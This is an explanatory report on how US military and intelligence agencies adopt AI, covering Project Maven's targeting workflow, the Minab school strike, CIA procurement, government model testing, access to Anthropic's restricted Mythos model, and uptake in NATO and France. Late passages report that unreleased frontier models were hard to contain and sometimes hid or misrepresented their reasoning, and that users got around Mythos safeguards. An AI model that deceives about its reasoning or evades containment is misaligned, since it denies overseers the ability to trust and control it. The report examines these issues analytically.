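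Google was one of Maven's first suppliers. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped in 2025. Maven kept using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. The protest did not stop the project, because Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place.

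At first, units viewed Maven's detections in whatever program they already used for drone footage. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations, including Palantir and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, on a dedicated platform for viewing them. Cukor knew Palantir's software from Afghanistan, where it had once shown that American forces had raided the same place at least 20 times. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System.

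### From a sensor to a strike

Staff used to move information about a target by hand through eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO. Cukor estimated that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Maven puts the whole process on one map. The steps below draw on CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and on Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of how the software was developed.

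1. The software collects drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, find possible targets and put a yellow box around each one.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. Staff work out which candidates are lawful targets and put them in order of priority.
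5. The software ranks the forces that could strike a target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it.
7. After the strike, sensors record the damage and staff store their assessment in the system.

People therefore have several chances to stop a mistake, but only if they have time to look. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst who has just confirmed 50 trucks may not look closely enough to notice that the next box contains a bus. Army leaders hope that units will eventually choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

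### Where language models come in

Maven's first models analysed images, and computer vision still does most of the detection. Palantir added language models through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024, the company announced that it would use the platform to bring Claude to classified networks, and other companies' models have since replaced Claude there.

A vision model can mark a missile launcher in a photograph, but it can't answer questions about it. With a language model, an analyst can ask in plain English what has changed around a bridge this week. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also suggest courses of action and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

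CSIS saw unpublished Palantir documents that describe several such tools. One lets users ask questions about documents they upload, and another provides assistants with access to their organisation's own information. A third searches the disclosure rules to help staff decide whether they may share a piece of intelligence with an ally. These decisions are notoriously slow, and mistakes in them are usually easier to catch than mistakes about targets.

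An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither number comes with a published measurement. Much of what outsiders know about these tools comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, which show what the software can do but not how often commanders in Iran acted on its suggestions.

### Testing it on soldiers every 90 days

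In 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which specialises in deploying quickly to crises, began testing the software for choosing targets. It ran the tests in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match regular exercises, so soldiers quickly found out whether a new feature worked, and one complained early on that it didn't.

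Palantir's engineers sat with soldiers during the exercises and went with them on deployments, teaching them the system and noting what annoyed them. Soldiers also learned when to distrust it, which is a good sign because that is safer than trusting it all the time. When they noticed that changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to improve it. At other times they switched failing algorithms off.

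Flexible contracts made this pace possible. About 70% of the money came through a broad research agreement that let the corps set goals without fixing detailed requirements. The contractor ECS Federal could add and drop suppliers quickly, and the programme sometimes gave two suppliers the same task to see which did better. At least 21 companies took part, and some worked at a loss or before they had a contract, which start-ups often can't afford to do.

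This looseness had drawbacks, as GAO found with the vague delivery terms in another part of Maven. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the Maven team managed its contracts successfully but should document its methods better. Both findings suggest that the project relied heavily on a few people's judgement. Cukor and Joe O'Callaghan, the Army colonel who led the work at the corps, each understood military operations, the technology and government contracting. Probasco considers that combination essential to the project's success.

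General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, also protected the project. He judged it by how efficiently it handled targets rather than by a list of software milestones. He later led Central Command and championed Maven there too, so the command's staff already knew the software well when they fought Iran in 2026.

Probasco's explanation is persuasive, but it is based on one successful project. Other projects may have had keen generals and engineers in the field and still failed, and a study of Maven alone can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

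### From Ukraine to the budget office

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps was able to use Maven in a real war. By May, its staff were regularly using it to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Maven then spread across the US military, and a five-year contract in May 2024 paid for expansion to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

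Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. The number more than doubled in the eight months before January 2026 and roughly doubled again over the next eight months. James Mazol, the Pentagon official who gave the figures of 50,000 and 100,000, linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. The war may have sustained the growth, but it doesn't seem to have made it much faster.

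The official user counts are also hard to reconcile. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven had seen a "four-fold increase in users" and, a few lines later, that it had "over 50 thousand users". If Maven already had 50,000 users in January, a fourfold increase would have brought the total to 200,000. The first figure may have covered only the Middle East, or the second may have been out of date.

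Many of the newer users probably have little to do with targeting. Stanley said in September that Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps has ordered its units to file situation reports through an app inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop, and it expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The user count therefore includes marines who were ordered to use Maven, and their use is little evidence of whether the software is good.

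The Army official in charge of its Maven training plan said the software was reaching units so fast that instructors had to hurry to keep up, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. Instructors were preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators, which may be long enough to teach the controls but leaves little time to teach how the models fail.

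Permanent funding came last. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which means formally approving it and giving it its own place in the budget. In his memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), Feinberg promised "stable funding and resourcing". The Pentagon also asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access.

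In August, however, an official said the department was still evaluating its options, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that it met the deadline. Stable funding may help Maven last, but most of the growth in its use came earlier, under temporary research funds and ordinary contracts.

### Twenty people and two thousand

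The best-known claim about Maven's effect comes from the CSET study, in which Probasco writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with a team of roughly 20, matched the performance of a US military team that had more than 2,000 staff. The larger team handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many people consider it the most efficient in the military's history.

The study is based on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise. The interviewees were soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the project, so most had some reason to think well of it. Probasco doesn't give the number of targets per hour, the error rate or the definition of "performance" used in the comparison.

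The conditions were also very different, because the corps was firing at practice targets while the 2003 team was fighting a war against people who were trying to hide. The figure of 20 probably leaves out the engineers who build the models and maintain the data feeds. Twenty years of ordinary progress in computers and networks must explain part of the difference. The comparison is decent evidence that Maven greatly reduces the staff needed, but it is not a measurement of a hundredfold gain.

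Published figures on accuracy are scarce and old. The finding that most detections were wrong dates from the first years in Somalia, and the models have had years of improvement since. Even if the current error rate were only one object in 50, a model would make 20 mistakes in every 1,000 labels, and the harm would depend on how many of those the analysts caught.

### The war with Iran

Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the software. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

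These numbers show that Maven could cope with a large war. They are weaker evidence of how much Maven contributed, because the total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available and how many targets planners had listed beforehand. Stanley's claims about speed are also hard to use. In the statement to Congress, Stanley says that Maven cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and then that it cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East "from weeks to hours". These may be different steps, but Stanley doesn't define either.

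On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike on an Iranian school. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, brought that account to a wider audience through a partisan newsletter, but its headline goes further than the reported findings. It is not known whether a language model played any part.

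David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. That is quite likely, but the software could still be at fault. If the map shows an old picture of a building, the person approving the strike can make the same mistake as the algorithm that proposed it.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and started using AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could work well if the checking system has newer or different information from the system that suggested the target. If both rely on the same old image, the check will miss the error and the school will stay on the target list.

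### Does it save civilians?

Supporters argue that better detection protects civilians. Maven was not used in a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and one member of the Maven team claimed that they would have lived if resistance at Google hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone video. This claim is a guess, and the strike went wrong for particular reasons, but software could plausibly sometimes spot a child whom a tired analyst misses.

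A Google engineer who opposed the original contract complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined Maven's early use in Somalia. It found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase is weak evidence that Maven caused the harm, since the operators had at first unplugged it and the number of strikes can change for other reasons. But the finding does count against citing those years as proof of Maven's benefits.

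The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Suppose Maven halves the chance that a strike kills civilians, and commanders respond to the faster process by ordering three times as many strikes. Each strike is then safer, but civilian deaths rise by half. It is unclear whether this has happened, because the Pentagon hasn't published error rates for strikes with and without the software. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards and clear responsibility for performance in his March memo. Publishing some of the test results would help a great deal in answering the question.

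### One company in the middle

Maven began with many suppliers competing, but Palantir's platform now connects its parts. The Pentagon has shown that it can replace the language model in Maven. Replacing Palantir would be much harder, because the department would have to move the maps, data connections and approval process to another platform, then retrain 100,000 people. Each time Maven replaces an older system, the military also loses a possible fallback.

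Critics worry that Palantir's position now lets it win work without competing. In August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir", directing officials to find up to $243.9 million for the company's services by the end of March 2027. *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the money is for speeding up weapons production, with no stated link to Maven, and that the memo doesn't name the products. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) points out that the memo also omits the justification officials must give for buying without competition. A Pentagon official replied that such memos are standard practice and not exclusive to any company, but declined to name another company that had received one.

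The case for a single platform is that, before Maven, the military had many suppliers and its staff spent their days copying coordinates from one screen to another. Palantir says its platform accepts other companies' software, and it has demonstrated Maven using detections from an outside system. That leaves room for competition in models and sensors, but not in the platform itself. The five-year contract from 2024 should expire in 2029. The Pentagon will have more bargaining power in the next negotiation if it can move its data and workflows to a rival in a usable form.

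## How do intelligence agencies get frontier models, and do they get them before the public?

Intelligence agencies buy frontier models from the same few companies as the armed forces, but they publish much less about it. Most of their spending is secret, and the CIA doesn't appear to have disclosed how many of its staff use AI. The public record consists mainly of speeches, two presidential directives and leaks. It suggests that most analysts work with older models than they could use at home, while some specialists at the NSA, the electronic spying agency, have had a model that the public could not get.

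### Top Secret clouds and in-house tools

In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract with Amazon Web Services for a commercial cloud that the whole intelligence community could use for Top Secret work. In 2020 it awarded a follow-on contract to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Agencies can order a model through these clouds once the provider has installed it there, but air-gapped hosting delays this step. Agencies can also buy a government-only version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

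Agencies also build their own tools. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the intelligence community were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that summarised public and commercially available information. Osiris ran on unclassified data, which made it easier to approve but meant it could not draw on the agency's secret reporting.

Little is publicly known about which language models analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency use. The agency's part of Maven mostly recognises objects in images. The NSA is creating an AI centre as part of a reorganisation that was due to run from October 2026 to January 2027, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026).

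The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates all these agencies. In NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House made the director jointly responsible for several tasks. One is to set up exchanges for data and models, accessible from several separate networks, so that one agency can reuse what another has bought or built.

### The CIA's purchasing reforms

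The CIA used to need as long as 24 months on average to buy a technology for the whole agency, and at least nine more to assess its security. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026) that the process often took three years or more, by which time the technology was out of date. The agency announced a new purchasing framework in February 2026, promising less red tape and better vetting of suppliers, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026). It now aims to complete most purchases within six months and lets more junior officials approve them.

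Ratcliffe said that the CIA had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. The total doesn't show how large the purchases were, how many involved AI, or how many had passed a security assessment. If the six-month goal excludes the assessment, and the assessment still takes nine months, a new tool will take 15 months to reach an officer. Even six months is a long time for a model, given that OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 in about four.

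The CIA has also reorganised the offices involved. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact. Ratcliffe admitted that the agency had not always coordinated its approaches to them well in previous years. The former Directorate of Digital Innovation, now called the Directorate of Mission Systems, has given up hacking and open-source intelligence to concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. That focus should help with AI, because a model is of little use to an officer whose files are spread across incompatible databases.

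The CIA also wants several suppliers. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic the month before, though Ellis didn't name the company.

### What the CIA says it does with AI

Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The number of projects is a poor measure of uptake, because a project could be a trial with five users or a search tool that everyone uses daily.

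Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the CIA report as written with no human involvement, though somebody presumably chose its subject and decided who should read it. The CIA has not published the topic or said whether analysts found mistakes, so the report is better evidence of the agency's willingness to experiment than of how well the technology works.

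Ellis expects that within two years all of the agency's platforms for analysts will include AI "coworkers". These would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards for analysis. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents.

### Compartments, sources and Americans' data

A Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle an analyst to read every Top Secret document. Agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Suppose an analyst may read intercepted calls from a foreign ministry, but not the reports of a spy who works there. A model that searches both could reveal that the spy exists by correctly answering the analyst's question.

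The software therefore has to check the user's permissions before it fetches each document. Training the model on the documents is riskier still, because its weights may retain secrets that any later user could extract. Ratcliffe wants to standardise the CIA's data and combine more of it, which would make a model more useful but also make a permissions mistake more damaging.

Intelligence also has to be traceable to its source. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's own journal, explains that policymakers can't sit in on another government's meetings, so they delegate that work to an intelligence service. They usually can't check a claim themselves, so they need to know how good the source is. If three agencies report a coming coup and all three reports go back to the same embassy driver, a model might count them as three confirmations. Adding a link to each report wouldn't solve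 the problem, because the links could be accurate without showing that the reports share a source. Someone has to notice that the driver is behind all three, and the detail that would show it may be in a compartment the model can't access.

American law also complicates the NSA's use of frontier models. When the NSA monitors a foreigner abroad, it also collects messages from Americans who write to that person. Rules limit when an analyst may search for those Americans, and intelligence reports usually hide their names. These rules are largely designed for searches that a person types and can explain. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything about the foreigner, the model could bring up an American's name and connect it to other records, even though nobody searched for it. An agency can program the model to hide names, but it would then have to test how often that fails.

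### Testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for risks to national security. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

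By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently remove or reduce a model's safeguards for these tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack learns little if the model refuses to try. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

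This access is for testing a model, not for using it in everyday work. An evaluator might spend two weeks trying to make a model break into a practice network, then write up the results, but a CIA analyst still couldn't use that model to summarise a cable. Testing does help the agencies learn what capabilities are coming, so they can start preparing their defences.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

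President Trump extended this early access in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells officials to create secret tests of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Developers and the government would choose those partners together.

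Several accounts, including Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, say that the 30 days come before public release. The difference between public release and release to trusted partners matters because partners may have a model for months before the public does, if the public ever gets it. The government's lead over the public could therefore be much longer than 30 days.

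A draft in May allowed a window of up to 90 days, but some people in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of worries about American competitiveness.

The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models. It mentions conditions on "use" and confidentiality but doesn't specify them, so the agreement with each developer would have to settle whether the NSA can only test a model during the 30 days or can also use it in its work.

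### Did the NSA use Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. About 40 organisations got access, and most of those using it scanned their own systems for flaws. The NSA was among the organisations with access, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

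That report relied on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Later evidence leaves little doubt that the NSA had the model. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (The Next Web, 2026). Two weeks later, parts of the agency lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

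Warner's remark describes a test in which the government attacked its own systems to find their weak points. Finding a flaw is easier than using it to break in and steal files, and a US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified flaws quickly without necessarily exploiting them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*.

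The NSA may also have used Mythos against foreign targets, but this is less certain. Warner's account supports only the defensive use. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a Financial Times report that the NSA did use it against foreign targets, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If the report is right, the NSA had gone well beyond testing.

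None of this necessarily broke the Pentagon's own ban. The deadline for removing Anthropic's products was not until September, and NSPM-11 later allowed waivers. But adopting a new Anthropic model in April is hard to describe as winding down. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that a tool for finding flaws is less dangerous than a model built into its targeting software, since nobody's life depends immediately on its answer, but the designation did not distinguish between the two.

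Technology chiefs at civilian agencies said in June that they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Who else could have it

Anthropic extended its programme around the start of June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including water and healthcare bodies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Later that month the US government ordered the company to limit its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US citizens, because someone had found a way around their safeguards. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that the order also cut off close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to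 models it was testing.

By 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Officials were therefore deciding who could use a particular model in the same month that the president disclaimed any licensing scheme.

OpenAI has restricted its own models too. On 1 September, it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking skill, and that it would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). With this kind of release, people using the same model can have access to quite different abilities.

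### Ahead of the public, or behind it?

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered agencies to buy faster to close a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The White House has a reason to stress this gap because it wants faster buying, but ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that the gap is real, and classified networks are harder to supply.

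Some government hacking specialists got access to a frontier model before the public. The NSA had Mythos when almost nobody outside Anthropic did. Access can also vary within an agency, so one employee may have a model early while a close colleague does not.

| Group | Most advanced models within reach | What they can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Some staff at the AI companies | Unreleased models | Write code, do research and train other models |
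| CAISI's evaluators | Some unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Test them |
| Parts of the NSA and selected organisations | Restricted models such as Mythos | Look for flaws in software; in the NSA's case, reportedly also attack foreign systems |
| The public | General releases | Whatever the supplier's usage policy allows |
| Most staff on classified networks | Older general releases or government versions | Work approved for that network |

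The companies that build frontier models use them before anyone else. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release.

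The gap seems to have grown since. Mills (2026), who spoke to more than two dozen sources, reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies now hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources are anonymous, but public evidence supports at least part of their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The NSA employs many mathematicians to make and break codes, so it has an obvious interest in such a model.

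Agencies could therefore close the gap named in NSPM-11 and still be far behind the companies. CAISI may have tested some of these models, but that wouldn't give analysts access to them.

It isn't clear that agencies should want these models yet. Mills's sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. NSPM-11 directs agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay" and to make sure the AI they use is controllable, but an agency probably couldn't do both with these models.

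Some people want AI companies to keep their strongest models in-house and sell products made with them. That might work for a drug company, but it would suit an intelligence agency much less. To get an answer, the agency would have to show the company its secret question or persuade the company to run the model on a classified network, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the model in-house.

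### Should the government get the strongest models first?

The best reason for early access is defence. If a model can find thousands of flaws in common software, the people who run power grids and military networks need time to fix them before criminals have the same tool. The head start may not last long. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, warning that China may be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hope. That is a reason to fix flaws quickly, and perhaps also to give hospitals and water companies access soon after the NSA.

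Governments also need to test models themselves, because otherwise they can't tell whether a company's warning is accurate or just marketing. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an administration official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" over Mythos but also said that the government has a responsibility to evaluate every model. The British institute tested Mythos and found it substantially more capable at hacking than any model it had tried before, which counts against the accusation.

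Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives object to officials deciding case by case who gets access, and want rules instead. A bank that gets Mythos in June can repair its systems before a rival that has to wait until September, and neither may ever learn why one got it first. Published tests would make the choice fairer, though Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, pointed out that companies might train their models to game them. Keeping the tests secret, as the June order does, makes gaming harder but outside scrutiny nearly impossible.

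Early access also gives officials and companies favours to trade. A developer hoping for a large contract has a reason to let an agency use a model for more than testing, and an agency that relies on the model has a reason to review it leniently. CAISI is less exposed to this because it doesn't run spying operations, so it makes sense to keep testing there as far as possible. It can't do all the testing, since much of the government's hacking expertise is at the NSA.

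The NSA's position is the most awkward part of the arrangement because the agency both protects the government's classified networks and breaks into other countries' networks. If it used an unreleased model to find a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and a foreign army use, reporting the flaw would protect the hospitals, but keeping it secret would preserve a way into the army's network. The June order sets up a clearinghouse, run by the NSA and other agencies, to share flaws and distribute fixes, but it doesn't require the NSA to hand over the flaws it finds.

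## How does uptake compare in Britain, France, Israel, NATO and China?

NATO and Britain buy much of their military AI from American companies, and Israel has run some of its own military AI on American cloud services. France wants a domestic supplier and is prepared to wait for one. China's armed forces are asking for Chinese models, though outsiders can't tell how many units use them. Much less information is public about all five than about the United States, and only France appears to have a published count of users.

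### NATO

On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. The agency took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, one of the shortest times in NATO's history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025).

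NATO saved time mainly by holding no competition. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy Maven from Palantir alone, and a SHAPE representative called the software "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that American commands were already heavy users. NATO therefore didn't have to design a new system or compare bids, and no losing bidder could sue, as Amazon did over the Pentagon's cloud contract. It also bought for one command, so the 32 member states didn't each have to adopt the software. But NATO had no rival offer to compare with Palantir's price and performance, and it did not announce the price.

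Getting the software into use took longer than buying it. NATO expected to start using it within 30 days of the April announcement, and in August 2025 it was training selected staff at its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway (Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). By March 2026 Maven was running at SHAPE and at a joint headquarters in the Netherlands, and another joint headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to follow in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander in Norfolk, told Janes.

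NATO declared the Maven Smart System fully capable on 22 June 2026, about 15 months after buying it. NATO's security board cleared it for unrestricted use on the alliance's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Any earlier classified use presumably relied on a narrower approval.

NATO's Maven can run models from any supplier, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that staff and developers built more than 50 applications into the system during 2025. In the most specific published example, a modest one, the organisers of an exercise in spring 2026 used Maven to automate the script and the imaginary enemy's responses. NATO hasn't published user numbers or said how often commanders rely on the system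 in real operations. Nearly all the evidence comes from NATO or Palantir, which both have reason to call the purchase a success.

Most of the criticism of NATO's Maven comes from France. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said NATO's version has different databases and functions from the American one and "certainly not the same performance", according to UNDEF's *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a repost of a C4ISRNET report. He also said Maven hadn't adopted the standards that let different countries' command systems exchange data during a mission. Palantir replied that Maven follows the principles of those standards and that the company was working towards certification. Justel was promoting a French competitor, but his criticism about standards was fair, because certification was still incomplete more than a year after the purchase.

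AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* lists outdated culture and bureaucratic complexity among the obstacles facing the task force's director, who has also had to deal with standards. A quick purchase does not fix the culture or the bureaucracy.

### France

France's main supplier of language models is Mistral, a Paris company. The defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, and the ministry described the memorandum as a step towards a strategic partnership. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

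The framework agreement that France's armed forces ministry awarded to Mistral AI sets the terms once, and offices then order what they need. It covers the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). By October 2026 the ministry's uses for Mistral included a unit of ground robots called Pendragon, as well as drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, according to Thierry's *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (2026).

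For office work, France's defence ministry opened its own AI assistant, GenIAI, in late 2024, about a year before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. GenIAI runs on the ministry's internal network, where it translates, summarises documents and helps with administration. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, reports that it had over 100,000 users in April 2026, a bit over a third of the ministry's roughly 270,000 employees. By then, GenAI.mil had reached about 40% of Pentagon staff in under five months. The Pentagon's tool therefore appears to have spread faster, though the two counts may define "users" differently.

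The French Army has also built a language model called Berthier for staff officers. They use it to pull together information and draft possible courses of action, and commanders then decide.

France's counterpart to Maven is Arcadia, a command system involving Mistral, Thales, Safran and Airbus. Each command post has its own servers, linked to those of the other posts, rather than relying on a central cloud. If a missile destroys one post or jamming cuts its connection, the rest can carry on with the data they hold. The army tried Arcadia in two exercises before taking it to a NATO interoperability exercise in Poland in June 2026, which Euronews (2026) covered beforehand.

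Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French procurement agency, told Reuters that a version of Arcadia would be ready for the field by mid-2027 and that the agency would award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 (The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*). *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) gives the end of 2027 as the earliest date. The dates may refer to different milestones, such as a first usable version and general service. Arcadia builds on a data project called Artemis that began in 2022, so by either date the whole effort will have taken about five years.

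Arcadia, which insisted on French suppliers, failed to win European Union funding because the evaluators found it too typically French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). The shortlisted bids each brought together around ten manufacturers from several countries. France has since looked for partners. In July 2026 President Macron and Chancellor Merz of Germany signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as the starting point, according to Stanciuc's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's military* (2026). InternetUA's *Франція та Німеччина хочуть створити європейську альтернативу Palantir* (2026) reports a weaker commitment, in which the two governments promised only to "consider" building one.

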